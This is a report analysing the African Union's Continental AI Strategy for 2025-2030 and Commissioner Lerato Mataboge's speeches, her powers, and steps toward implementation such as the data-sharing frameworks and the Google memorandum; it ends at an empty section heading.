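# Lerato Mataboge and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

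## What does the Continental AI Strategy ask for, and who must carry it out?

The Continental AI Strategy is the African Union's plan for how the continent should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence between 2025 and 2030. The African Union (AU) has 55 member states. Its secretariat, the African Union Commission in Addis Ababa, wrote the plan and coordinates the work under it through its Department of Infrastructure and Energy. Lerato Mataboge, a former South African trade official, has headed the department as commissioner since March 2025. Her predecessor, Amani Abou-Zeid, oversaw the drafting of the strategy, which was almost eight months old when Mataboge took over.

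### From working group to adoption

African communications ministers first addressed AI together in 2019, when they asked member states to form a working group on it and study a common African position. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) covers the later steps. In November 2023 the ministers approved a conceptual framework. In February 2024 the Executive Council, the AU body of member states' ministers, endorsed it and told the Commission to speed up work on a full strategy. The Commission held online consultations in April, with technical support from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and had a text ready for ministers in under four months.

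More than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June 2024, and the ministers unanimously endorsed the text, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). Despite that headline, formal adoption was up to the Executive Council, which met in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July. On 19 July, Abou-Zeid said the council had approved the strategy "yesterday", according to CGTN's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024), so the decision was made on 18 July. She also presented the strategy at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, as outgoing commissioner, according to the African Union's *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025).

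### The focus areas

The foreword and executive summary name five focus areas: harnessing benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation. Section 2.4 of the same document lists six. The extra one is governance and regulation, which the executive summary treats as part of managing risk. Under these headings sit fifteen action areas:

| Focus area | Action areas |
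|---|---|
| Harnessing benefits | AI in public services; AI in priority sectors such as agriculture and health; adoption by private firms; start-ups |
| Building capabilities | Data and computing; skills; research and innovation; information integrity and media literacy |
| Minimising risks | Ethical principles, including inclusion and diversity; technical standards for safety and security |
| Stimulating investment | Public and private investment |
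| Fostering cooperation | Cooperation within Africa; partnerships with other regions; a larger African part in global AI governance |
| Governance (separate only in section 2.4) | Governance systems and regulation, regional and national |

**Harnessing benefits.** The African Union's top priorities for AI adoption are agriculture, health and education, followed closely by climate adaptation. The strategy proposes a centre of excellence for each of these four sectors to collect examples of working AI systems and share them between countries. It also proposes a regional database of AI uses in government, and small public-service trials in selected countries before any wider roll-out. Most of the other actions here are to "raise awareness" or "support" efforts, but the strategy also proposes developing AI-powered early warning systems for floods, droughts and other extreme weather.

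The part on **building capabilities** starts from a shortage of compute, the processors and data centres needed to train and run AI models. By the strategy's figures, Africa had 15% of the world's people in 2023 but 1.8% of its large data centres, and existing capacity met about a tenth of African demand. Power cuts make the shortage worse. The proposed remedies include regional pools of shared data, a model AI curriculum that countries can adapt, and training kits for teachers, diplomats, members of parliament and journalists. The strategy argues that Africa needs green data centres and more investment in computing, but none of its five actions on data and computing commits the AU or a government to build a data centre or buy processors. The closest are research on what infrastructure AI requires and forums to encourage investors.

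**Minimising risks.** The strategy covers risks including biased training data, job losses, disinformation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. Among other actions, it proposes investing in AI for African languages and carrying out impact assessments before and after a system goes into use, to find harm to women and under-represented groups.

On stimulating investment, the strategy argues that AI development in Africa should depend primarily on African governments and companies, so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities". The actions are modest: assessments of how ready countries are for AI investment, a toolkit for governments and firms, and awareness-raising. There is no estimate of the whole programme's cost.

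**Fostering cooperation.** African experts are often absent from international talks on AI because travel is expensive, information is scarce and few officials have the technical background. The strategy therefore proposes workshops to agree common African positions before major global meetings, and a mechanism for the Commission to coordinate with member states, other AU bodies and the regional economic communities (groupings of African states, such as the East African Community). It also proposes a regional instrument on moving data across borders. This part contains most of the fundraising plans, including a regional fund for responsible AI that would draw on African and international development money, private capital and philanthropy. Seeking international money partly conflicts with the aim of relying on African money, though such a fund could help during the transition.

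On governance, states should start with their existing laws, such as those on data protection, consumer rights and competition, before looking for gaps that need new rules. The strategy's actions include model AI legislation for states to adapt, independent national institutions that can enforce standards and offer redress, and public registers of the AI systems in use, with details of incidents and how to complain.

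### The safety proposals

Four of the strategy's proposals deal most directly with AI safety. Three are in the part on safety and security, and the fourth, an ethics board, is in the part on governance.

- **A centre of excellence on AI safety and security.** It would analyse risks in the digital sphere and risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure.
- **An Annual Conference on AI Safety and Security in Africa.** The Commission would host it, for member states, international organisations and companies.
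- **An expert group on peace and security.** Its members would assess how AI affects conflict on the continent and help African states take part in global talks on the subject.
- **A regional, independent AI Ethics Board.** It would review applications from research groups that seek to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with the potential to affect African societies significantly.

The ethics board is the most ambitious of these, since it would review systems before they are built, but it is also the least detailed. The strategy sets no threshold for "large-scale", does not require developers to apply, and does not specify what would happen if the board objected. Many of the largest models that Africans use come from companies outside the continent, and the strategy does not explain how a regional board would oversee them.

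The document uses "safe and secure" fairly narrowly, to mean keeping unauthorised and malicious people out of AI systems, preventing data breaches, and finding and containing those that do happen, which is close to ordinary cybersecurity. Its list of threats is broader and includes cyberattacks, fraud, synthetic media that erode trust in government, and failures once generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) becomes part of infrastructure or weapons. The document also describes a military scenario in which a system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side goes on alert, the other does the same, and the false prediction starts to come true.

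The strategy gives much less space to the possibility that an advanced system might itself act against its developers' intentions. At the June 2024 meeting, Nthati Moorosi, the Lesotho minister who chaired the committee's bureau, raised the "alignment problem", the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The African Union quotes her asking that Africa's needs and contexts count when the world addresses it. The strategy does not name the alignment problem, but it recommends that the Commission lead African participation in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". It also calls for African-led research on long-term risks and for incentives for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail so that others can fix it.

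Several of these bodies would be new, which may be a difficulty. At the February 2024 session that endorsed the conceptual framework, the Executive Council also recalled a moratorium on new AU structures. The African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees* (2024) stressed that the measures in it should have no financial, legal or structural implications for the AU. That session was five months before the strategy's adoption and does not settle what the council intended in July. These limits may help explain why the strategy speaks of "designating" centres of excellence, since that title can go to an existing institution, whereas an ethics board or an expert group is harder to set up that way.

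### The timetable

After preparation in 2024, the work has two phases with a review between them.

Phase 1, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national AI strategies, fundraising and training, both at the AU and in member states. The African Union also schedules the creation of an AI advisory board and the naming of the centres of excellence for these two years. Much of the expected output is documents and meetings, such as proposals, toolkits, forums and workshops. A mid-term review in 2027 is meant to refine the indicators and improve implementation. Phase 2 begins in 2028 and covers what the strategy calls "core projects", which leaves at most three years for them before the plan ends in 2030.

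The AU is to develop an African AI readiness index and a public web dashboard to measure progress. Member states are to evaluate their national strategies, including budgets and targets.

Most of the strategy's actions have neither a named owner nor a date, and none has a budget. These details would naturally go in the five-year implementation plan, a separate document that the Commission must write under the strategy. The plan must allow for the wide differences between member states in electricity, connectivity and skills. Without it, reviewers in 2027 would have little beyond the strategy's general aims to measure progress against.

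### Who does what

The Commission coordinates and assists. Besides the implementation plan, its tasks include research on the risks of AI to African societies, an inventory of existing AI research centres, the annual safety conference, finding new sources of funding and helping governments write their own strategies.

AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency, runs programmes. The strategy lists no tasks specifically for it and refers only in general terms to the AU's "implementing agencies", so the division of work between it and the Commission is not clear. This is an old problem at the AU. At the Accra session that adopted the strategy, the Executive Council repeated a 2022 instruction to set up a working group on overlaps and duplication among AU organs, agencies and departments.

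The same session approved the AU's budget for 2025, and the figures in the African Union's *Decisions* (2024) show how far both bodies depend on outside money:

| 2025 budget | Total | For programmes | From international partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Union Commission | $255.9 million | $161.2 million | $140.0 million |
| AUDA-NEPAD | $88.4 million | $78.1 million | $64.6 million |
| Whole AU, including peace operations | $608.2 million | $441.2 million | $353.7 million |

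Partners were to supply 58% of the total, and the council, citing austerity, capped member states' assessed contributions at $200 million. These sums cover everything the bodies do, from salaries to health programmes, not just AI, but they suggest that a new AI programme would probably need a donor.

Member states have the most to do. The African Union gives them the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domestication, which means turning the continental strategy into national strategies, institutions, laws and budgets. Governments are to declare AI a national priority, raise domestic money for it, train and keep specialists, and write rules for the safety and security of advanced systems. The regional economic communities work between the African Union and national governments, mainly by encouraging investment and coordinating their members. The African Union also asks companies and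 foreign donors to help, mainly with data, computing and skills.

No state has a legal duty to do any of this. Under the African Union's *Rules of Procedure of the Assembly and the Executive Council*, the council's regulations bind every member state, and its directives bind states to an objective but let them choose the means. Recommendations, declarations, resolutions and the like are non-binding and serve to "guide and harmonise" the views of member states. Only regulations and directives carry penalties for non-implementation. The strategy uses non-binding language. It "calls upon" governments to act, and in the foreword Abou-Zeid urges them to speed up domestication.

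A treaty would bind the states that ratified it, but treaties are slow. The AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data protection, adopted in 2014, entered into force only in June 2023. The AU could produce a strategy in months, but it cannot enforce one against a government that ignores it.

### Mataboge and the powers of a commissioner

Mataboge came to the post from trade policy. According to her official biography on the African Union's *Département des infrastructures et de l’énergie* page, she founded and ran Trade Invest Africa before becoming a deputy director-general in South Africa's Department of Trade, Industry and Competition. South Africa's foreign ministry, DIRCO, describes Trade Invest Africa in *South Africa congratulates Ms Mataboge on her election to the AU Commission* (2025) as an initiative for partnerships between governments and business that emphasizes trade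 within Africa. According to the Panafrican News Agency, the Executive Council chose the new commissioners on 12 February 2025. Their term is four years, renewable once.

She took the oath on 13 March 2025. Her department has divisions for energy, for transport and mobility, and for the "information society", which covers digital policy and therefore AI. Combining them makes some sense because data centres need reliable power as well as network connections, but it also means she has to divide her time among AI, roads, airlines and electricity grids. allAfrica's *Her Excellency Lerato Dorothy Mataboge Takes Oath As African Union Commissioner* (2025) lists digital transformation among the priorities she gave her staff that day, along with universal access to electricity and better road, air and rail links.

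The Commission's statutes make each commissioner responsible for carrying out all decisions, policies and programmes in their portfolio. Commissioners answer to the Commission's chairperson and may not take instructions from any government, including their own. The edition of the statutes used here dates from when there were eight commissioners; there are now six. In practice, Mataboge can have her department work on the implementation plan, draft proposals for ministers, bring governments together and look for partners.

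Mataboge cannot order a member state to write an AI strategy, pass a law or spend money. She also cannot adopt the AU's budget or create a new AU organ, which are powers of the Assembly of heads of state. If the regional AI fund took the form of an AU special fund, the chairperson would have to establish it with the Executive Council's approval. Agriculture, health, and peace and security each have their own commissioner, so she would need a colleague's cooperation on some parts of the strategy, such as the expert group on AI and conflict. If a government does nothing, the Commission can offer help and report the lack of progress to the Executive Council, whose members are ministers of the same governments.

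## What has Mataboge said about AI in Africa?

Mataboge gave her fullest speech on AI three weeks after taking office. She has since spoken about AI on a panel in Addis Ababa and at a signing with Google, and she made a related case for networks and power at Davos.

### Kigali, April 2025

On 3 April 2025 Mataboge addressed the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali, Rwanda. The two-day meeting drew more than 1,000 policymakers, business leaders and others, according to The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper. The African Union published the full text of her speech.

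Mataboge's main demand was for "coordinated and proactive African participation" in writing the rules for AI. She argued that rich countries and powerful technology companies get most of AI's benefits, and that the current patchwork of international norms leaves out entire regions. That could widen the digital divide and produce "disconnected and incompatible AI governance regimes". She also called for a fairer distribution of AI-related resources. She proposed mild measures: help with training, joint research and "voluntary technology and knowledge sharing". The owners of the technology could decline to take part, and she did not specify how much money or computing power a fair share would involve.

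Mataboge also warned that without African expertise and good local datasets, AI from outside the continent would "perpetuate and exacerbate existing biases", weaken national sovereignty and democratic values, and help spread disinformation and hate speech, with consequences for peace. She proposed building African capabilities and adapting AI to local conditions. She called AI a "dual-use technology", a term that usually refers to civilian and military uses, but immediately turned to its economic potential.

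To show that Africans are already adopting AI, Mataboge cited $550 million invested in AI for health care between 2020 and 2023, nearly 350 start-ups in digital health supply chains, and services that provide information to more than 33 million small farmers. She named no sources for these figures, and some seem to include digital services in general. A start-up can track vaccines or send farmers advice without using AI. She also said the African AI ecosystem could be worth $10 billion by 2056, a date so distant that it may be a misprint.

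Parts of the speech closely follow the strategy's foreword, which her predecessor signed. In it, the African Union describes Africa as laying the foundations "to become an integral participant in the AI revolution", and Mataboge used almost the same words in Kigali. The speech is therefore better evidence of the AU's position than of her personal views.

### Addis Ababa, May 2025

The next month she joined a panel at a policy dialogue on AI in Addis Ababa, attended by participants from over 40 African countries. According to the African Union's press release *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority as High-Level Dialogue Calls for Investment* (17 May 2025), she named four obstacles to wider use of AI: weak digital infrastructure, a shortage of skills, a lack of high-quality datasets and a lack of funding.

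Mataboge has spoken about gaps within Africa as well as the gap between Africa and the rest of the world. She said four countries (Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Egypt) received more than 83% of the money invested in African AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025, and that AI should narrow the digital divide, not widen it. The African Union does not give a source for the 83% figure, a total in dollars or a definition of an AI start-up.

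Taken at face value, the 83% figure measures where investors' money went over three months. It does not measure the number or quality of each country's start-ups or how many people use their products, and it excludes government and university spending. A few large deals can change a quarter's result in a small market, and the figure also depends on whether a company is counted in the country where it has its headquarters or in those where it does business. The figure supports her general point that funding is very uneven, but a full year or more of data would be much stronger evidence of a lasting pattern.

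Mataboge also warned that brain drain is depleting Africa's supply of specialists. According to the press release, the continent has 3% of the world's AI talent. She wanted the next generation of AI builders to be African, "educated in Africa, and working to solve African problems". Brain drain makes the four obstacles harder to tackle separately, because a government that pays to train engineers may lose them if they have no computing power to use and no company to hire them.

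### Davos, January 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Mataboge spoke about networks and electricity, which AI depends on. The African Union's *AUC Commissioner Mataboge at Davos 2026 Declares Africa the Architect* (2026) does not mention AI, so the connections to AI below are this report's, not hers.

Mataboge told a roundtable on a fibre backbone of high-capacity cables linking African countries that over 80% of Africa's internet traffic leaves the continent. Data bound for a neighbouring country may go to Europe and back, which raises costs and makes African states dependent on foreign routes. One project the AU is promoting would link Algeria, Niger, Nigeria and Chad.

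Most people use a large AI model by sending requests over a network to a data centre, which runs the model and sends back the answer. A better African backbone would not shorten the distance to a data centre in Europe. But good links between African countries would let a data centre in one country serve its neighbours, and so have enough customers to justify buying expensive processors. The links would also make it easier for researchers to share large datasets. The 80% figure does not distinguish traffic that takes a needless detour from traffic to services hosted abroad, and a backbone alone would not bring those services to Africa.

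Mataboge argued for baseload power, a supply that runs around the clock, to support industrialisation. Data centres also need it. The AU backed member states that are developing nuclear power, noting that Africa has about 20% of the world's identified uranium but uses 0.6% of the world's nuclear electricity. Nuclear plants usually take many years to plan and build, so new ones would do little for AI before the strategy ends in 2030.

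Mataboge looked for funding from African institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, which together manage over $1 trillion. She also discussed with Daniel Mminele, chairperson of the South African bank Nedbank, how African financial institutions could attract other domestic money to energy projects by taking on some of the risk. This fits the strategy's aim of relying mainly on African funds. But the institutions manage the $1 trillion for savers and policyholders, so only part of it could go into infrastructure. *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?* (Munga, 2026) cites an African Development Bank estimate that the continent has an infrastructure shortfall of $68 billion to $100 billion a year. Moving 5% of the $1 trillion would raise $50 billion once, which is less than one year's shortfall.

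### Later in 2026

Mataboge explicitly mentioned AI again on 17 February 2026, when she signed a memorandum of understanding with Google at AU headquarters. She described the strategy as a framework for AI that is "ethical, responsible, inclusive, and development oriented", according to the African Union (2026). She told the students in the room that "tomorrow's success will depend on your participation". She did not explain in either remark what responsible AI would require of a company such as Google.

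She has also met Ayman Essam, the chief external affairs officer of the African mobile operator Vodacom, to discuss digital infrastructure and AI, according to Telecompaper's *Vodacom Group and African Union Commission discuss developing digital infrastructure and AI*.

In July the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched its AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva. ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* lists Mataboge among the founding members. One of the commission's aims, which the ITU calls "AI Access", is to close gaps in infrastructure and skills, particularly in developing countries, which is close to what she asked for in Kigali. Munga, who studies African technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wants the commission to use its "AI trust" focus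 area to address job losses, state surveillance and security incidents involving AI agents. Mataboge could raise those subjects as a member, though her membership doesn't show what she will say.

### Her themes and the strategy's

| Focus area | Kigali | Addis Ababa | Davos (AI not mentioned) | Google signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harnessing benefits | Health, farming, finance | Start-ups in public services | Digital services for remote communities | Inclusive digital economies |
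| Building capabilities | Infrastructure, data, compute, talent | Infrastructure, data, skills | Fibre and power | Students' participation |
| Minimising risks | Bias, misuse, disinformation, lost sovereignty | A wider digital divide | Dependence on foreign routes | "Ethical, responsible" AI |
| Stimulating investment | A general aim | Funding gap | African institutional money | None |
| Fostering cooperation | Global rules, shared technology | None | Cross-border networks | Partnership with Google |

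Mataboge has touched on all five focus areas, but she has said most about capabilities, access and investment. She discussed risk most fully in Kigali, where two of the nine aims she listed for carrying out the strategy were about protecting people from bias or misuse. In her other statements, she discussed risk mainly in terms of inequality or dependence.

Whether Mataboge "seldom" speaks about safety depends on how broadly safety is defined. Many researchers count bias, disinformation and malicious use as safety issues, and she raised all three in Kigali. She did not mention loss of control in that speech, and it does not appear in the AU's accounts of the other three events. Loss of control means that an advanced system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

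That is weak evidence about what she thinks. Only the Kigali speech is a full text, while the other three accounts are press releases with a few quotations each. The African Union lists three of her speeches on her department's page, and only the Kigali one has AI in its title. She gave the other two in September 2025, at a summit with Caribbean states and a dialogue on minerals for the energy transition. The list leaves out panels and interviews, such as the television appearance announced in eNCA's *Africa hosts first global AI summit*.

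### The case for more attention to safety

A large group of African researchers and practitioners wants AI policy to focus much more on safety. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) argue that lower AI use in Africa does not make the risks less urgent. The risks may be more severe there, since many countries have fewer resources to deal with the harm. Their examples include altered audio and social media bots in Kenya's 2022 elections, ChatGPT accounts that produced comments to influence Ghana's presidential election, and deepfakes during the Tigray war in Ethiopia. Some of their other examples, such as false rumours about Ebola in 2018, are about disinformation in general and show little about what AI adds.

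Activists in Zimbabwe fear that the authorities will use facial-recognition cameras in Bulawayo for surveillance. Activists raised similar concerns in Uganda, where police said such cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects. In Kigali, Mataboge traced the harm from AI to foreign systems and a lack of local expertise. More local expertise could reduce bias against African languages and people, but a government can also use a well-made local system to watch its critics.

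The researchers and Mataboge are closer on dependence. Segun and colleagues describe the expansion of American and Chinese technology companies as "something of a digital land grab", and point to Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in African data centres. If foreign firms own the new infrastructure, building it faster could increase the dependence that Mataboge wants to reduce, even if the data centres are in Africa.

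By their count, only 26.8% of the states measured had done anything concrete on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute. They propose:

- policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable people first
- an African AI Safety Institute
- public education about AI
- an early warning system, with tests of AI in at least 25 African languages
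- an annual AU forum on AI safety and security, much like the conference already in the strategy.

### Reasons for her emphasis

The best argument for Mataboge's priorities is that safety work needs much of the same infrastructure. To check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Amharic, a regulator needs test questions in Amharic, specialists who can judge the answers, and reliable power and internet connections. Only 5% of Africa's AI talent can get the compute they need, according to Munga, and only 53% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa have electricity. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, argues that without massive investment in power, connectivity and computing, the continent's ambitions for AI governance "will remain aspirational".

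This is a good reason to build infrastructure early, but a poor reason to delay safety work. Africans can already use foreign AI services on their phones, and those services can cause harm long before a regional data centre opens. Public education, incident reporting and safety conditions in government contracts depend far more on trained officials and legal powers than on processors.

Her portfolio is probably another reason, since she is responsible for infrastructure and energy, while other AU officials often speak on security. On 20 March 2025 the Commission's chairperson, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, warned the AU's Peace and Security Council about terrorists' use of deepfakes, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, in a statement published by the African Union. Citing Bankole Adeoye, the commissioner for political affairs, peace and security, he said a new advisory group on AI, peace and security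 had held its first meeting that month. In May Adeoye warned journalists in Nairobi that AI could deepen disinformation, according to Bantu Gazette's *African Union Urges Responsible AI Use to Safeguard Press Freedom* (2025). Looking only at Mataboge's speeches would therefore understate how much the AU talks about misuse. Even so, her department coordinates the whole strategy, including the safety conference and the ethics board.

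## What has Mataboge's office done to put the strategy into practice?

Since Mataboge took office, the Commission has co-hosted a continental dialogue on AI, supported a G20 initiative, drafted rules for sharing data and signed a memorandum of understanding with Google. However, the Commission does not appear to have published the implementation plan, which should set dates and costs for this work and name the officials responsible.

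### The implementation plan

The clearest sign that a plan exists is an African Union statement that Future Media News (2025) carried on 5 April. In this account of remarks by Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, the Commission's chairperson, at the same Kigali summit where Mataboge spoke, the African Union said it was supporting member states "through its five-year Implementation Plan". There appears to be no public text of this plan, and no public record that ministers approved one or that the Commission estimated its cost.

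The statement lists seven kinds of support, including help with national AI strategies, partnerships between governments and companies, and policies to keep skilled workers. All seven are already recommendations in the strategy, and the list has no dates, sums or responsible officials. The Commission may have a detailed draft that it has not released, or the AU may have used "implementation plan" loosely to mean the strategy's own actions. In a communiqué six weeks later, participants at the Addis Ababa dialogue asked the Commission for another document, an "AI Africa Policy", and did not mention the implementation plan.

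AUDA-NEPAD issued a separate document, the *AI Roadmap for Africa*, in February 2025, a month before Mataboge took office, with guidance from an AU panel of experts on emerging technologies. The agency presents the roadmap as a way to turn the strategy into "actionable steps", which is roughly what an implementation plan would do, but calls it a complement to the strategy. The roadmap's first stage runs from 2025 to 2027, while the strategy's Phase 1 ends in 2026 and is followed by a review in 2027.

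Some of the roadmap's proposals overlap with the strategy's. AUDA-NEPAD wants an AU AI Investment Fund, an AI Governance Advisory Council and a dashboard to track progress. The strategy already provides for a regional fund for responsible AI, an advisory board and a dashboard. A published implementation plan could settle whether the AU wants one fund or two, and who should run them. Without such a plan, a donor interested in an African AI fund has no public guidance on whether to approach the Commission or AUDA-NEPAD.

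### The Addis Ababa dialogue

The Commission, the Ethiopian government and the Institute for Security Studies convened the dialogue of 17 May 2025, where Mataboge was a panellist. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, opened the event, and Selma Malika Haddadi, the Commission's deputy chairperson, gave the opening address, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025). Souhila Amazouz, a digital policy expert in Mataboge's department, moderated a panel on governance and cooperation.

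The participants declared AI a strategic priority for the continent. They asked the Commission to write the AI Africa Policy, called on all African countries to adopt AI strategies and laws, and backed a "Continental AI Governance Mechanism". They also wanted regular assessments of AI's risks to Africa. The full communiqué does not explain how the new policy would differ from the strategy, which was then only ten months old. It is also unclear whether the mechanism would regulate AI or just help governments coordinate.

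The communiqué has no budget, and its only deadline is for a second meeting alongside the AU summit in February 2026. It has less authority than an Executive Council decision because the heads of state and ministers who took part were not meeting as an AU organ. Their requests put some political pressure on the Commission but give it no new powers.

Ethiopia promoted AI as a priority for the continent at the February summit, according to ITWeb Africa's *AU Summit highlights Africa's AI ambitions*, but there appears to be no public report that the second dialogue took place. The heads of state also appointed Abiy as AU Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health, according to Africa CDC, the AU's public health agency. This could keep AI on other leaders' agendas, though it was one of several health appointments, and Africa CDC, not Mataboge's department, is to support his work.

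### The G20 AI for Africa Initiative

On 30 September 2025, during its G20 presidency, South Africa hosted a conference on AI for Africa in Cape Town with UNESCO and the AU. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, praised the AU for its work developing the AI for Africa Initiative, but did not specify which part of the AU had done the work. Haddadi's *Keynote Statement* at the conference greets Mataboge as a guest.

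G20 leaders included the initiative in their Johannesburg declaration in November. According to TechCabal's *Africa at the centre*, it is a voluntary platform to encourage access to computing power, training, representative datasets and infrastructure in African countries, so no G20 member has to contribute. TechCabal asked who would run it, whether it would attract substantial funding, and whether Africa would remain a priority once the United States took over the G20 presidency in 2026. The South Centre also mentioned that an "AI for Africa Fund" was being explored, but gave no amount.

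The British government responded the day after the conference with *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. It promised £1 million towards a £2.75 million programme to test which AI tools help people in Africa and Asia, and announced an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace at the University of Cape Town. The hub is to study AI risks, build tools to detect them in several African languages, and train students and policymakers.

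The hub would be an obvious candidate for the strategy's centre of excellence on AI safety and security. For now it is a university project with British and Canadian support, and the UK Government mentions no AU role in it. The hub is also the twelfth lab in an existing programme, so it might have received the money without the G20 initiative.

### Rules for sharing data

Mataboge's department has a more direct part in the AU's work on data. From 1 to 4 December 2025, experts from member states and the regional economic communities met in Addis Ababa to review three draft frameworks, as the African Union announced. Amazouz, by then in charge of the department's Information Society Division, opened the workshop, according to MEA Tech Watch's *AU Advances Continental Data Governance Frameworks to Accelerate Digital Single Market* (2025). The drafts cover:

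- data categorisation and sharing, with common standards for protecting sensitive data while letting people use the rest
- cross-border data flows, with mechanisms for moving data securely between countries
- open data, with guidance for governments on making public data available.

Such rules would help AI developers because one country may not have enough data for a useful system. A team building a tool to recognise crop diseases across East Africa, for example, might need farm records from several governments. If one government treats the records as public and another as sensitive, the team may not be able to combine them lawfully. The second draft could become the regional instrument on cross-border data that the strategy proposes.

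The German development ministry and the European Union supported the workshop through a programme that AUDA-NEPAD and German Development Cooperation help run. The next step was to submit the finished frameworks to the AU's policy organs for formal adoption, but MEA Tech Watch gives no date for this. The drafts implement the AU's 2022 Data Policy Framework, which predates both the AI strategy and Mataboge's term, so the AU would probably have needed the drafts anyway.

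### The Google memorandum

The memorandum of understanding with Google is the AI agreement most clearly tied to Mataboge, because she signed it herself. Charles Murito, who directs Google's government affairs and public policy in sub-Saharan Africa, signed for the company on 17 February 2026. The African Union lists five priority areas:

- AI, digital and cloud infrastructure
- AI talent and skills
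- research, education, innovation and centres of excellence
- entrepreneurship, start-ups and small businesses
- policy, governance and responsible AI.

The announcement summarises the memorandum but does not reproduce it. The summary mentions no sum of money and no data centre or other facility that Google would build. Companies and public bodies often use such memoranda to agree on a direction before negotiating contracts, so the missing details are not unusual, but they make it hard to know what either side has to do.

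Google's own plans are more specific. Murito described several of them four days before the signing, in a company blog post:

- Google aims to train 3 million students and teachers by 2030, according to the African Union.
- With Apolitical, a training platform for public servants, Google is supporting AI training for 50,000 officials in Ethiopia. It wants to extend the programme across Africa with the Commission and the UN Economic Commission for Africa.
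- Schools and universities are to get free access to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and NotebookLM, its tool for working with documents. This starts in seven countries.
- Google and the Commission are working to include the company's AI flood forecasts in regional plans for responding to crises.

The flood forecasts may be the most immediately useful item. Murito (2026) recounts in *Africa's AI Opportunity* that the charity GiveDirectly used them in Nigeria to deliver aid before the water rose, so that families could leave or stock up on supplies. The training targets are harder to judge. Three million people are about 0.2% of Africa's population, and neither Google nor the AU has specified whether "training" means an hour online or a full course. CIO Africa's *AUC Signs Partnership With Google To Advance Africa's AI & Digital Capacity* (2026) calls the 3 million a commitment, but in the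 AU's announcement it is only an aim. Google had already announced the Ethiopian training and the free education tools, so it is unclear how much the memorandum added to them.

The AU's headline presents the deal as a way to advance "Africa's Sovereign AI and Digital Capacity". The announced programmes build little sovereign capacity by the strategy's standard that African AI should rest mainly on African investment. Google pays for the programmes, owns the tools and can change the terms on which Africans use them. No African institution gets its own processors or model. This contrasts awkwardly with Davos, where only weeks earlier Mataboge's delegation had promoted infrastructure based on sovereignty and what the AU called "domestic resource mobilization".

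But the deal does not violate the strategy, which also recommends seeking technical and financial help from global companies. Training can also contribute to sovereignty no matter who owns the data centres, because officials who understand AI systems can ask suppliers better questions, write stricter contracts and notice when a product does not work.

Murito uses "sovereign" in a different sense when he describes a separate alliance between Google and the World Bank. The alliance aims to help African countries build networks for identity, payments and data exchange on open-source protocols. If other companies can also supply systems that work with those protocols, a government can replace Google without rebuilding everything. This kind of sovereignty depends on being able to switch suppliers, not on where the money comes from, and African governments could probably get it sooner than they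 could get large data centres of their own.

Training could make it harder for ministries to switch suppliers. In TechTrends KE's *The African Union Turns to Google on AI as Global Investment Accelerates*, the Kenyan technology writer George Kamau explains that officials may learn on one company's tools, and their ministries may then organise work around them. Government contracts often run for three to five years, with renewal terms that favour the existing supplier. By the time a ministry considers an alternative, changing may cost more than staying. Kamau does not oppose the training, but argues that it also shapes the market and "does not, on its own, create sovereign compute capacity".

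This prediction is plausible, but Kamau gives no example of an African ministry that Google's training has locked in. He also overstates the deal's reach when he writes that it brings Google's products into policy offices across all 55 member states. The Commission cannot make a government use Gemini, and the first programmes cover far fewer countries. It is harder to answer his question about whether data from African classrooms will help local researchers or mainly Google. Murito promises "enterprise-grade data protection" for the education tools but does not explain what Google may do with what teachers and students type into them.

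The fifth priority area, policy and governance, creates a conflict of interest. Google would be one of the main companies subject to African AI rules, and it is helping to train the officials who may write and enforce them. Murito argues that the greatest risk is "missed use", or failing to benefit from AI. That argument is fair for flood warnings but much weaker for uses such as police facial recognition, and a company that sells AI has a commercial reason to make it. The Commission could reduce the conflict by having independent experts teach the parts of the course on risk, regulation and buying AI systems.

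The AU's general position is that sovereignty does not mean isolation. In Cape Town, almost five months before the Google signing, Haddadi said it meant "entering in partnerships from a position of strength". She said sovereignty would require, among other things, investment in computing power, protection of African data as a strategic asset, and intellectual property that Africans own. Google's announced programmes do little for computing investment or African-owned intellectual property, and their effect on data protection depends on terms that are not public.

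The principle is reasonable, since few countries could develop advanced AI without foreign technology. It is less clear that the AU has a position of strength. At the May dialogue, Haddadi put Africa's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 1%. Africa's market probably gives the AU more leverage, because Google has competitors. Microsoft, for example, has promised $50 billion by 2030 to expand AI in emerging markets, according to TechTrends KE. If member states agreed on common conditions for buying AI, such as the right to audit a system and to move their data to another supplier, a small country could insist on terms it would struggle to get alone. The Commission could propose such conditions, and publishing the memorandum would show whether it has already asked Google for any.

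### Talks with Vodacom and Nigeria

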